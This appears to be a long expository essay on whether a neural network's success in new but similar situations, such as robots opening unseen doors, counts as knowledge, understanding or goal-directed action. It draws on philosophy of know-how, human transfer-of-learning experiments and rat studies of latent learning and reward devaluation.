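# When a neural network's success in new but similar situations counts as applying knowledge to a goal

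## What is being asked, and the terms needed

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such programs often do well in situations that their examples did not include. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether to call this knowledge, understanding or just success.

Suppose a robot controlled by a neural network has practised on a hundred doors and now meets a new one. It turns the handle, pushes and goes through. Did it know something? Did it understand doors, in the sense of having some grasp of how handle, latch and hinge work together? And did it use what it knew to get through, or did the sight of the handle merely trigger a series of movements that tends to end on the other side? One can answer yes to the first question and leave the others open. A tenant may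 know how to open a sticking front door by lifting and shoving it, without knowing why the lift helps. The same tenant, lost in thought, may open the door of the wrong office skilfully but without any purpose in doing so.

Robots like this exist. In *Video2DoorTraversal*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a simulated copy of a single door, then used it to steer a real robot, with wheeled legs and one arm, at three real doors of similar construction. The robot got through in 85 of 105 attempts. This result helps answer the first question but provides very little evidence on the other two.

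### How a network learns, and why researchers hold cases back

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. In the robot that Tang and colleagues built, the input is two depth images (pictures in which each point records a distance) and nine readings of the robot's own state. The output is a set of commands for how fast to drive, how fast to turn, and what the six joints of the arm and the gripper should do. A layer turns its input x into σ(Wx + b), where W and b hold adjustable numbers called weights and σ is usually the function max(0, z), which replaces any negative number with zero. Large networks have billions of weights.

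Training changes the network's weights. The network produces an output for a training example, and a program measures the error, which is how far the output is from the desired one. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats many times. For the door robot, the desired outputs came from 200 successful demonstrations per door, and the error was mainly the difference between the network's commands and the demonstrated ones.

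After training, a network's weights normally stay fixed. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) points out that the networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, do not keep learning while people use them, and that training does not store ready-made replies in them. So any information the robot uses at a new door must already be in its weights or come from its cameras at that moment.

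A good score on the training examples proves little, because a lookup table that stores a separate answer for each example would score perfectly. Networks can do something close to this. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on examples with randomly assigned labels. The networks reproduced the labels without error, even though there was no pattern to find. With real labels, the same kind of network also did well on new examples, and only testing on new examples could distinguish the two outcomes.

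For this reason researchers keep some cases, called held-out cases, out of training and use them as a test. *BC-Z* (2022), an earlier project on robots that learn by imitation, trained its door-opening network on 12,000 demonstrations in 24 real meeting rooms and 36,000 in five simulated ones, then tested it in four other rooms. An attempt counted as a success only if the door ended up open far enough for the robot to enter and the robot was touching nothing. In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) worked with cabinet and microwave doors, among other things, and bought new furniture for their tests.

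Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. Transfer is applying something learned in one task or setting to another. Success on the hundred-and-first door is generalisation, while a robot that could apply what it had learned about doors to drawers, or to a photograph of a broken latch, would show transfer. The distinction is not sharp, since a network that trained in a simulator and then works on a real door has already changed settings. Etukuru and colleagues also moved their networks to a different make of robot arm without retraining. But they trained a separate network for each of five tasks, doors and drawers included, so their results cannot show whether practice on doors helps with drawers.

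### Similar in what respect

Calling a situation "new but similar" raises a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in 1972. Any two things share an unlimited number of properties and differ in an unlimited number of others, so calling two doors similar conveys nothing definite until one says in what respect. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) takes the objection seriously and replies that comparison itself supplies the respects, in ways that psychologists can study.

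Suppose a robot has learned to open a door that has a lever and swings away from it. One new door is the same colour but has a round knob. Another has the same lever but swings towards the robot. Which new door is more like the old one depends on whether the goal is to match the colour or to get through.

Whether a case is new also depends on what the robot's designers did. The network in *Video2DoorTraversal* uses depth images, which contain no colour, so a repainted door is hardly a new case for it. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that uses ordinary colour images, so paint could matter a great deal. In the simulator, its designers varied the look of panels and handles, the type and size of the door, latch behaviour, hinge resistance and handle position. After that training, a handle ten centimetres higher is hardly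 new either.

The phrase "unseen door" thus covers different achievements. In *BC-Z*, both the training rooms and the test rooms had doors that swung from the left and doors that swung from the right. Etukuru and colleagues left out round knobs because their robot could not turn them. Tang and colleagues used only push doors and left pull doors and other handle mechanisms to later work. A robot that had practised only on push doors and then opened a pull door would give much better evidence of having learned something about doors than one that opened a familiar door after it was repainted, even if both succeeded equally often.

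A network also may not generalise in the ways that seem natural to people. Freeborn cites a test by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who used only even numbers to train a small network to return whatever number it received. The network worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, even though a person would see 7 as very similar to 6.

What people treat as similar depends on what they know. Medin and colleagues report a study of infants aged ten to twelve months who had handled particular cups. Infants without special experience extended what they had learned to objects that looked similar overall, but those who had found out that the bottom of a cup helps to hold things in used that feature to generalise instead. The features a learner uses to generalise are therefore evidence of what it has learned, and two robots with the same success rate could use different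 ones.

### Two meanings of "without explicit instruction"

People often say that a trained network succeeded without explicit instruction. This can mean that nobody stated a rule during training. *Video2DoorTraversal* did use a rule to produce its demonstrations, in the form of a program with seven named steps, from driving up to the door to letting go of the handle. The network received the images, the robot's readings, the resulting commands and some labels that marked progress, but not the program. Rewards are not stated rules either, though they can reflect a good deal of a designer's knowledge. For example, the humanoid's designers tied the rewards to the stage of the task that the robot had reached.

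The phrase can also mean that nobody gives instructions at the test. The door robot meets this condition trivially, because its network produces only door-opening commands and nobody needs to ask for them. Someone playing an unfamiliar game without a rule book has a harder job, because they must find out both what the moves do and what counts as winning.

### Knowing how, knowing that, understanding and goals

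"Knowing how" is practical knowledge that a person shows by doing something well, whether or not they can explain it. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, gives dancing the tango and riding a bicycle as examples. "Knowing that" is knowledge of a fact, which a person can state and use in many tasks. Someone who knows that turning a door's handle draws back the latch can use this fact to open the door, repair it or explain why it will not shut. The contrast comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most philosophers since his 1949 book have held that the two kinds of knowledge are largely independent.

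Understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. *The Value of Understanding* (Grimm 2011) traces the idea to the Greek word *episteme*. Grimm thinks the word is closer in meaning to seeing how the parts of the world are systematically related than to "knowledge", a common translation. Freeborn proposes a thinner account, meant to fit machines as well as people. On this account, a system understands a property of a thing if it contains an internal model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the parts of the model to the parts of the thing, and the system can derive at least approximate predictions from the model.

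Freeborn makes "without memorising" precise by way of length. Let D be the data, H a hypothesis about them, and L the number of bits that the shortest suitable code needs. The hypothesis captures something only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

that is, if stating the hypothesis, and then whatever it leaves unexplained, takes less room than listing the data outright. A list of a hundred doors with a hundred sequences of movements saves nothing. "Turn the handle, then push on the side away from the hinge", with a few notes for awkward doors, saves a lot. Freeborn adds that saving room is not enough, since a network may do it by relying on some feature of the background that happened to go with the right answer in training. His account is generous in another direction: an athlete who reliably catches balls understands something about their flight, on his view, without any physics. Others would call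 that knowing how and leave it there.

A goal is a result that an action is for. Psychologists call an action goal-directed, rather than habitual, if it depends both on knowledge of what it brings about and on how much that result is currently worth. Lin warns against inferring goals from competence, and would reserve words such as "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. For example, the robots of Etukuru and colleagues tried again up to ten times after a failed attempt, which raised the average success rate over the five tasks from 74.4% to 90%. The network that moved the arm had no part in the decision to try again. A separate language model used the camera frames to judge whether the attempt had worked, and if it had not, the system sent the robot back to its starting position. The retries therefore don't show that the network wanted to open a cabinet, though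 an onlooker would naturally conclude that the robot did.

### Whether reliable success is enough

Some hold that knowledge is just reliable success in new cases. This fits the traditional view that knowing how is a kind of ability, and it fits everyday practice. Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, points out that to check whether a girl can play the piano, we ask her to play. He concludes that deep networks produce knowing how, though in general not knowledge backed by a theory that explains why it holds. Someone who takes this view can still set a demanding test, with many doors that differ in many respects and every failure counted. They reject the further requirement of some internal feature, which nobody imposes on the pianist.

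Others hold that success is only evidence for something further, such as an internal model or a grasp of a principle, and that the evidence can mislead. Carter and Czarnecki, in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, describe a popular objection to the ability view, based on cases where someone can do something reliably but intuitively does not know how to do it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation because it has a stored reply for every possible turn, and sceptics about language models have compared the models to this machine.

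The disagreement affects how one interprets experiments. Etukuru and colleagues found that their networks had some success in every test environment, and inferred that the networks have "a general idea of solving the target task". This only restates the result if knowledge is reliable success, but if knowledge is something more, it is a hypothesis that needs a different kind of evidence. Tang and colleagues provide a little of that evidence. They trained their network to output, along with its commands, estimates of whether the gripper was holding the handle and how far the handle and door had turned. On real doors, these estimates rose as the events happened, and in simulation the robot did better when it was trained to make them. However, the estimates do not feed back into the commands, so their match with events does not by itself show that the robot's movements depend on them.

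Suppose two robots behaved alike at every possible door, one working from a few principles and the other from an immense list. No experiment could settle whether they differed in knowledge. But real lists are incomplete and real shortcuts sometimes fail, so both sides have reason to look for cases where a stored answer and a general method would lead to different behavior. Someone who thinks success is enough can treat most of these tests simply as harder new cases.

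Psychologists compare people who have drilled a procedure with people who know the principle behind it, using problems that the procedure does not fit. In experiments with rats, researchers make a reward worthless and watch whether the animal keeps working for it. The equivalent test for the robot would be whether it still opens a door when there is nothing left to fetch behind it. Researchers can examine the inside of a small network that learns clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, to work out whether it stores sums or calculates them. For ordinary addition in a language model, they investigate which of several possible rules produces the answers. The board game Othello is used for a two-step test. First, a probe, which is a small separate program, tries to read the position of the pieces from the activity of a network trained only on lists of moves. Then an intervention changes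 that activity, and researchers check whether the next move changes as predicted. Other experiments put what a network has learned about orbits, or a fact it has met in only one direction, to a different use. Experiments with the games CoinRun and Sokoban test whether a trained skill serves a goal, and which one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the aim.

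## Human learners: drill, practice and a taught principle

Teachers and examiners have to distinguish pupils who have learned a routine from pupils who have learned the subject, and one correct answer is seldom enough to do so. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, imagines two boys who get the same multiplication problem right. One gives the answer by rote while thinking about cricket, and the other is thinking what he is doing. An onlooker may see no difference between them. Ryle wanted to explain the difference without supposing an extra, hidden event in the second boy's head.

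### Habit and intelligent practice

Ryle starts from two ways of learning, drill and training. An army recruit learns to slope arms (bring his rifle to his shoulder) by repeating the same numbered motions until he can do them without thinking. Ryle calls this drill and thinks it produces habits. But a soldier isn't expected to read a map without thinking. Map-reading and marksmanship take training, which includes plenty of drill but also criticism and example, so that the pupil comes to use his own judgement.

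Ryle's example of a trained performance is a mountaineer who crosses ice-covered rocks in the dark, in a high wind. He watches what he is doing, makes tests, saves effort and is ready for emergencies. When he makes a mistake he tends not to repeat it, and when a new trick works he keeps it and tries to improve on it. Ryle calls a habitual performance "a replica of its predecessors". In intelligent practice, what happened last time changes what the person does next, so the mountaineer teaches himself to walk on ice as he walks.

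Psychologists who study goals use "habit" differently from Ryle. They mean a response that a situation triggers regardless of the result's current value, whereas Ryle's use depends on whether the person pays attention and improves. Someone who climbed a mountain with great care, but out of routine and with no remaining reason to reach the top, would be acting from habit in the psychologists' sense but not in Ryle's.

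Ryle thinks that no single sign shows whether a performance came from skill or luck, but that a modest collection of varied signs is usually enough. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye through skill can get near the centre again when the wind strengthens, the range alters or the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, his next few will probably land closer. He checks his breathing before he fires, and he can tell the man beside him how much to allow for wind and refraction. A drunk man who makes a brilliant chess move shows nearly no such signs. Most of his other moves break the rules, he would probably not repeat the move in the same position, and he cannot describe the threat he was under.

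This method reflects the view that skills are dispositions. Brittleness is a disposition, since a brittle glass would shatter if something struck it, even if nothing ever does. Ryle thinks that knowing how is a disposition too, but while a smoker's habit shows itself in smoking, knowing how shows itself in indefinitely many ways. What a person says is only one of them. If a skater insists that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle, his behavior shows that he has doubts.

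Williams (2008), in *Propositional Knowledge and Know-How*, objects that if knowing how to do something amounts to a long list of claims about what a person would do, and nobody can say exactly what is on the list, then nobody can know that anyone else knows how to do anything. Yet people surely know that Garry Kasparov knows how to play chess. The objection seems too demanding, since people also know that a glass is brittle without having tried every way of breaking it. But it does point to a practical difficulty, because anyone who tests a learner has to choose a few claims from an open-ended list, and a poor choice can make a drilled learner look like a trained one.

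A network whose weights stay fixed after training does badly on Ryle's test of improvement. If the door robot's weights did not change between attempts, no attempt benefited from earlier ones. The robot may still have had more than a habit. Training did change the network in response to its errors, and a mountaineer who could no longer form lasting memories might still cross the rocks attentively and well. Ryle's other test, success when conditions vary, applies to both people and networks.

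### Swimming in snow

Some lucky successes would recur even if the circumstances varied a good deal. Williams discusses a case from a 2003 article by the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which Sally is prone to mistaking snow for water. When an avalanche hits her, she makes swimming motions and survives, because these happen to be a good way to survive an avalanche. The verdict is that she does not know how to survive an avalanche, because only luck connects her mistake with the right movements.

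The case matters because Hawley had proposed that knowing how involves success in situations that may never arise:

If S knows how to do A in circumstances C, then S would succeed if S tried to do A in C.

This condition explains why a champion cyclist who has just lost a leg may still know how to ride a bicycle. He cannot ride one now, but he would succeed if he tried with both legs. It also explains how someone can know how to change a wheel without ever having tried. Sally's case shows that the condition is not sufficient, since she would succeed but does not know how.

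Repeated trials would expose the drunk chess player but not Sally, because she is *prone* to her mistake and so her luck would last. In a hundred new avalanches, she would swim out of every one that a person can escape by swimming. Neural network researchers would say that she generalises perfectly to held-out avalanches. To expose her mistake, a tester needs a situation in which snow and water require different behaviour. For example, she would presumably keep trying to swim after the snow had stopped and set around her. The tester could also ask her to advise a friend who is about to ski a dangerous slope, and she would not mention snow.

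Comparing snow to water is not what disqualifies her. Suppose she had recognised the snow and reasoned that moving snow carries a body along somewhat as a river does. She would have made the same movements, and most people would be much more willing to say that she knew what to do.

Williams finds a flaw in the story. Sally thinks she is in water, so she is not trying to survive an avalanche, and a condition about what would happen if she tried does not apply to her. He repairs the story by letting her recognise the snow and swim because she has misread a book about floods. The book's advice is bad, since swimming motions in a flood reliably lead to death, but the bad luck of getting this advice and the bad luck of misreading it cancel out.

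On Williams's own analysis, a person knows how to do something if she would usually succeed when she tried, *because* she has a reliable method. This excludes another of Hawley's examples, in which a woman bakes a cake by mixing whatever ingredients are closest to hand. They happen to be flour, butter, eggs and milk, but the method would have failed if they had been red wine, cheese and pickled onions. The analysis does not exclude Sally so easily, because the story assumes that swimming is a reliable method in avalanches. Williams also requires that the person be justified in thinking the method will work. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Hawley's view as successful action plus warrant.

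A misread flood manual is poor justification. But if Sally in the repaired case goes on to survive ten avalanches by swimming, she has a good record to rely on, and it becomes hard to deny that she knows how to survive one, even though she still has no idea why the method works. She would then be like another of Williams's characters, who can tell the sex of day-old chicks without any idea how he does it, and whom Williams counts as knowing how.

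Experts disagree about whether swimming helps in an avalanche. In the Los Angeles Times' *How to survive an avalanche?* (2012), John Snook, a forecaster at the Colorado Avalanche Information Center, recommends thrashing or "swimming". *Expert disputs swim-to-live theory of avalanche survival* (Best, 2007) traces this advice back to at least 1864 and reports that another Colorado specialist, Dale Atkins, has challenged it. If Atkins is right, a real Sally could not rely on swimming movements to save her. This does not affect the philosophical point, because the story can stipulate that the movements work.

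### Darts at an underwater target

Sally would have done better with some instruction, but it is not obvious what instruction adds for a learner who already performs well. Ryle thought that a boy could learn chess without hearing a rule, by watching games and noticing which of his own moves the other players accepted. A boy who could only recite the rules would not know how to play. But Ryle says he himself could not have learned the breaststroke without understanding his lessons, though he does not recite them when he swims.

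The American psychologist Charles Judd tested this in 1908 using refraction, the bending of light between water and air that Ryle's marksman allows for. Schoolboys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. One group had a lesson on refraction, while the other had only practice. At first the two groups did about equally well, since all the boys had to learn to handle a dart, and this could not be learned from the lesson. When Judd reduced the water to four inches, the boys without the lesson became confused and kept making large errors, while the others adapted quickly.

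A little geometry shows why the change was a good test. Light from the target bends at the surface on its way to the thrower's eye. If the thrower's line of sight continued straight on below the surface, it would pass over the target and meet the bottom beyond it, and a dart that follows this line does the same. Let *i* be the angle between the line of sight and the vertical, *r* the angle between the vertical and the light's path under water, and *d* the depth. Then

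sin *r* = sin *i* / 1.33, and overshoot = *d* (tan *i* − tan *r*).

For a line of sight at 45 degrees, *r* is about 32 degrees and the overshoot is about 0.37*d*, or 4.5 inches at a depth of twelve inches and 1.5 inches at a depth of four. A boy who has learned by practice to throw 4.5 inches short of where the target seems to be will hit it at twelve inches, but at four inches his throw will land three inches short.

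A boy might instead have picked up a rule of thumb, such as "throw short by three-eighths of the depth", and he would pass Judd's test. But the rule works only when his line of sight is 45 degrees from the vertical. In twelve inches of water, it always gives a correction of 4.5 inches. The overshoot would be only about 2 inches if he moved closer, so that the angle was 30 degrees, and more than 10 inches if he moved back until it was 60 degrees. Changing the depth would therefore show whether a boy had learned only a fixed correction, but detecting this rule of thumb would require changing the angle. Someone who knew the law of refraction could in principle handle both changes, and a different liquid as well.

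A boy who learns that shallower water displaces the target less knows which way to change his throw, but not by how much. The boys in Judd's experiment were hardly working out the amount with equations as they threw, which would explain why the taught boys needed as much practice as the others at the start, and why they still had to find their range again after the water level fell.

Judd described his experiment only briefly, in an article about education, and gave no table of scores, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or whether chance could have produced it. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment more carefully. Ninety boys of about thirteen or fourteen fired air rifles at a target under six inches of water and then under two inches. Each boy kept shooting until he hit the target three times in a row. One group received no explanation,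 a second received an explanation of refraction, and a third received that explanation and also learned that the displacement grows with the depth.

At six inches the boys without an explanation needed 9.1 shots on average. Those with the explanation needed 8.5, and those who also knew about depth needed 7.7. At two inches the averages were 6.0, 5.4 and 4.6. The explanations seem to have helped, and the fuller one helped more, so psychologists usually count the experiment as support for Judd.

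Hendrickson and Schroeder's results support Judd less strongly than they seem to. Every group needed about three fewer shots after the change, so the best-taught boys were about 1.4 shots ahead of the untaught ones both before and after it. Their percentage improvement was slightly larger, about 40% against 34%. But these figures do not show the effect Judd described, in which the lesson made no difference until conditions changed and then made a great deal. Earlier practice also did not leave the untaught boys helpless at the new depth. This may be because Hendrickson and Schroeder made a smaller change. At a 45-degree line of sight, a correction learned at a depth of six inches misses by 1.5 inches when the depth falls to two, half the error that Judd's change would cause.

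Neither experiment isolates the first throw at the new depth, which is the most informative one. A boy needs some idea of how depth matters to correct his aim on that throw, before he has seen a result. After seeing his dart land short, he can throw the next one further without knowing anything about light. By Ryle's standard this is still intelligent practice, since each throw changes the next.

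### Shared elements or a shared principle

Judd was arguing against Edward Thorndike, another American psychologist. In 1901 Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had trained people to judge, for example, the areas of paper shapes, and found that the improvement carried over only partly to shapes of other sizes and kinds. Thorndike concluded that practice at one activity helps with another only to the extent that the two have identical elements. This counted against the belief, held by many teachers at the time, that Latin or geometry trained the mind in general. Judd replied that learners carry over a general principle, if they have grasped one and see that it applies.

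The underwater target results partly support both Thorndike and Judd. Shooting at a target under two inches of water has much in common with shooting at one under six, including the rifle, the stance, the look of the target and the need to aim short. So if Thorndike is right, even the untaught boys should have gained from their earlier practice, and they did. The advantage of the taught boys fits Judd better. Thorndike could answer that the rule "aim short, and less so in shallow water" is itself a shared element. But the more freely he counts principles as elements, the less his theory rules out, and it then faces Goodman's objection to the word "similar".

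Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), studied tasks that have almost nothing in common on the surface. They used a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through, while a weak ray would harm neither. The best-known solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten thinks of this without help.

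Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that only small groups can pass. The general divides his army and sends a small group down each road so that they all arrive together. In one experiment, people read this story along with two unrelated ones, as if for a memory test, and then tried the tumour problem. About nine in ten found the solution when the experimenters hinted that one of the stories might help, but only about one in five did without the hint.

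Those who failed without the hint had just read the story, and the results with the hint suggest that most of them could have matched the army to the rays, the fortress to the tumour and the mined roads to the healthy tissue. They just didn't notice that the story was relevant. A failure to transfer something is therefore weak evidence that the learner doesn't know it. But a hint also makes the problem much easier, because the learner no longer has to search through everything else they know. A fair tester would try the new problem with and without a hint and report both results.

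Judd's boys didn't need to be reminded of the lesson, because the water, the darts and the target were all still in front of them when the depth changed. This may be one reason the taught principle appeared so effective in his experiment. In later work, published in 1983, Gick and Holyoak found that adding a statement of the principle to a single story did little to help people solve the tumour problem, but reading two different stories that both illustrated the principle helped a good deal.

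### Learners who adapt but cannot explain

Suppose a boy who has had no lesson hits a target under four inches of water as readily as one under twelve, starting with his first shot. He does equally well from nearer and further away, but he shrugs when asked how he does it. Does he understand what he is doing?

People like him are common. In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Gillies recalls that researchers in the 1970s tried to build computer programs from the rules experts follow, but the experts often could not state any. He also quotes Ryle on the witty man who can make good jokes and recognise bad ones but cannot offer a recipe. Few would deny that such people know how to do what they do, whatever their view on whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Recent philosophers disagree about whether such people also understand what they do.

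In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills analyses understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. For example, the dart lands too far away because light bends at the water's surface. Someone who understands why it lands there can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out from the bending of light that the dart will overshoot, and when she sees it overshoot, she can give the reason. She can also do these last two things in similar but not identical cases, such as when the water is four inches deep instead of twelve.

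The boy who shrugs falls short of this standard. On Hills's account, he may know how to hit the target, but he doesn't understand why darts thrown straight at it miss, because he can't explain it. A boy who could repeat the lesson word for word but had no idea what to expect in shallower water would also fall short. Requiring students both to explain a lesson and to apply it to a new case is close to what most teachers want from an examination. But the account depends on what counts as "similar but not identical". If the fortress and the tumour count as similar, then most people who read Gick and Holyoak's story did not understand why the general's plan worked, at least if they had to see the connection without help. That seems too harsh. If only another fortress counts, the requirement is easy to meet. Hills's account therefore needs some prior view of how different a case someone must be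 able to handle to count as understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, ask what people use the concept of understanding for. Everybody depends on pilots, doctors and mechanics, and has to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. A good track record takes a long time to collect and mostly covers routine cases, and two people with the same record may perform very differently when something unexpected happens. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that people look for understanding because it is a quick and fairly reliable sign of *robust competence*, meaning competence that extends to new conditions. For example, a few well-chosen questions about how an engine's parts affect one another can reveal more about a mechanic than a long list of routine repairs.

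They say that a system understands a domain if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps it to predict and compress data about the domain. They use the same inequality between description lengths as Freeborn does, and add that understanding is deeper the shorter and more accurate the model is and the more it covers. Some philosophers have equated understanding with robust competence, but they disagree, because understanding depends on how someone's mind is organised, and what she manages to do can have other sources. Achilles is formidable in many kinds of battle mainly because of his strength, speed and reflexes, whereas Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had grasped the shape of its orbit.

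The boy who shrugs could still qualify. Queloz and Beckmann allow that a model may be tacit, and mention the chess grandmaster whose feel for a position exceeds what she can put into words. They count a concise explanation as one sign of understanding, along with accurate prediction, success in hard cases and good answers to "what if" questions. Explanations matter so much among people because people have to earn one another's trust and teach one another. So the boy may understand how depth and angle affect his aim, even if he would teach it badly. But he may also be like Achilles, with a quick eye and hand that let him use each throw to correct the next. His first throws under new conditions would help show which is true.

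Patterned errors, another of their signs of understanding, are less useful here. They say that someone who understands makes errors whose pattern reflects the limits of her model, whereas someone who doesn't understand fails erratically. But the boy with a fixed 4.5-inch correction errs very regularly at four inches, and his learning is the shallowest of all. One could reply that he does have a model, though a very crude one that fits only one depth. In that case, a pattern in the errors shows that some model is present but is little evidence of how good it is.

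Queloz and Beckmann's most helpful question is which structure a learner has latched onto. A clerk could shorten an astronomer's records by abbreviating the words that recur in them. He would have found a real pattern in the notation, but not one in the sky, so he could not use it to predict where Venus will be next week. Similarly, in the version where Sally takes the snow for water, she may have an excellent model of how to behave in water, but that is the wrong subject. Queloz and Beckmann ask the same question about language models, whose success might depend on patterns in text or on patterns in the things the text describes. They expect systems trained only to predict well to end up with what they call opaque understanding, which allows accurate prediction but is too complicated for anyone to state or teach.

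In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) describes a more practical kind of understanding, such as a pianist has of the piano. He proposes that an agent understands a system in this sense if she has the skills to handle it robustly and successfully in pursuit of her goals, and is responsible for having acquired those skills. Good eyesight is a mere ability and not a skill, because most people did nothing to acquire it, and someone with perfect vision doesn't understand more than someone who needs glasses. A radiologist's eye for tumours on an X-ray is a skill, because she learned it by deliberate practice, has some control over how she uses it and deserves credit for it.

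This does not require her to explain her method. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists by the philosopher Luana Poliseli, who found that they often developed skills before anyone had spelled out the corresponding methods. He thinks this is to be expected, because somebody has to master a new method by experiment before anybody can describe its steps. The boy who shrugs therefore has pragmatic understanding if he got his aim by practising. On one version of the account, he must also recognise that he has the skill, which rules out people who are good at something but do not believe it. Stuart does not choose between the versions. If the boy had thrown perfectly at every depth from his first throw, he would have a remarkable ability but, on this account, no understanding.

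That last verdict depends on the condition of responsibility. The two boys would hit the same targets from the same places and differ only in how they became so good, so no test of their aim could tell them apart. Stuart defends the condition by arguing that understanding is an achievement we can praise people for. This is plausible for scientists, who are his main interest. It is less clear why someone who needs a marksman, or wants to know whether the marksman will cope with a change in the wind, should care about the condition.

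Stuart says that to be responsible for something, an agent has to be aware of the consequences of its actions and in control of them. He follows what he describes as the majority view among philosophers of AI, that current and near-future systems are not the kind of thing that can bear responsibility, though he admits that this view is controversial. He concludes that these systems cannot meet the condition for pragmatic understanding, however well they perform. Anyone who shares the majority view can reach his conclusion without an experiment, but answering Queloz and Beckmann's question about which structure a system has latched onto requires examining the system.

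## Rats: tests for acting on knowledge to reach a goal

Judd could assume that the boys in his experiment wanted to hit the target, but nobody can assume that a rat running through a maze or pressing a lever is pursuing a goal. The rat may know that there is food at the end of the maze and be on its way to get it, or the sight of each corner may just trigger a turn that food has followed in the past. Either way the rat will get faster with practice, so psychologists had to find situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

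### A maze learned before there was food in it

In the first half of the twentieth century, most theories of animal learning held that situations trigger responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* mentions a favourite comparison of the time, a complicated telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. In Thorndike's version, reward strengthens the connections, so an animal is more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if food followed it before. By this account, a rat that never finds food in a maze should learn little about the way through.

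Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930 with three groups of hungry rats, which ran a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day and another never did. The remaining group found nothing for ten days, then found food at the end of the run on day 11 and on every day after that. According to UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, an online textbook, the maze had curtains and swinging doors that kept a rat from seeing what lay beyond a junction until it had chosen a way. The textbook gives these average numbers of wrong turns:

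| Group | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food every day | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from day 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| Never any food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The numbers come from graphs, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the exact counts.

On day 11 the late-fed rats found the food only after they had finished running, so it could not have helped them that day. The next day they made less than a third as many wrong turns. Ormrod (2008) reports that they did as well as the rats that had found food every day, or even better. The extra day in the maze can't explain the change, because the rats that never found food also had it and did not improve.

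One meal can teach a rat that the end of the maze is worth reaching, but not which way to turn at each junction. If food had to strengthen every correct turn, the late-fed rats should have improved gradually from day 12, much as the always-fed rats did from the start. The always-fed rats took ten days to go from 30 wrong turns to 8. The late-fed rats had apparently learned the way while wandering the maze, but had no reason to use it until there was food to reach. Tolman called this latent learning.

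Textbooks often draw more from the experiment than it supports. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 of them and objected to, among others, the claims that the experiment proves animals can learn without reward and that only a map in the rat's head could explain the results. Even the rats without food cut their wrong turns from 30 to 16, so something else may have rewarded them, such as getting out of the maze. Psychologists who explained learning by habit could also adapt their theories. Clark Hull, one of the best known, later accepted that the reward an animal expects can affect how vigorously it carries out habits it already has. On a theory like his, the food brought out habits that the rats had formed earlier, which still means they had learned something before they had a use for it.

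The evidence that rats form a map is weaker. In a later experiment, Tolman and his colleagues taught rats an indirect route to food, then blocked it and offered them new paths leading in different directions. The rats favoured the one that led straight to the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, concludes that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence that rats take such shortcuts. Latent learning doesn't require the ability to take shortcuts, because a rat can know which turn leads to which place without knowing where the places are relative to one another.

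### A food the rat no longer wants

The late-fed rats gained a reason to use what they knew. Experimenters can also remove an animal's reason for doing something it already does well.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) first trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. The rats also received a different food whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another.

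Next, without using the lever, the experimenters gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods. For one group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food. The experimenters followed the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). After several such pairings, the rats ate less of that food.

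Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. In both experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the rats that had come to dislike the free food.

The control rats had also learned to dislike a food, and a later test confirmed that their aversion was about as strong as the other group's. So neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains why the other group pressed less. The groups differed in whether the lever had produced the food they now disliked. No rat had ever pressed the lever and then tasted something nasty. To press less, a rat apparently had to combine two things it had learned at different times: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is no longer worth having.

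This inference depends on keeping food out of the test. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat that didn't know what the lever does would press it, taste a pellet that now disgusts it, and press less because something unpleasant had followed the response. After a few minutes it would behave just like a rat that had known all along. When the lever delivers nothing, any difference between the groups must come from what the rats learned before the test.

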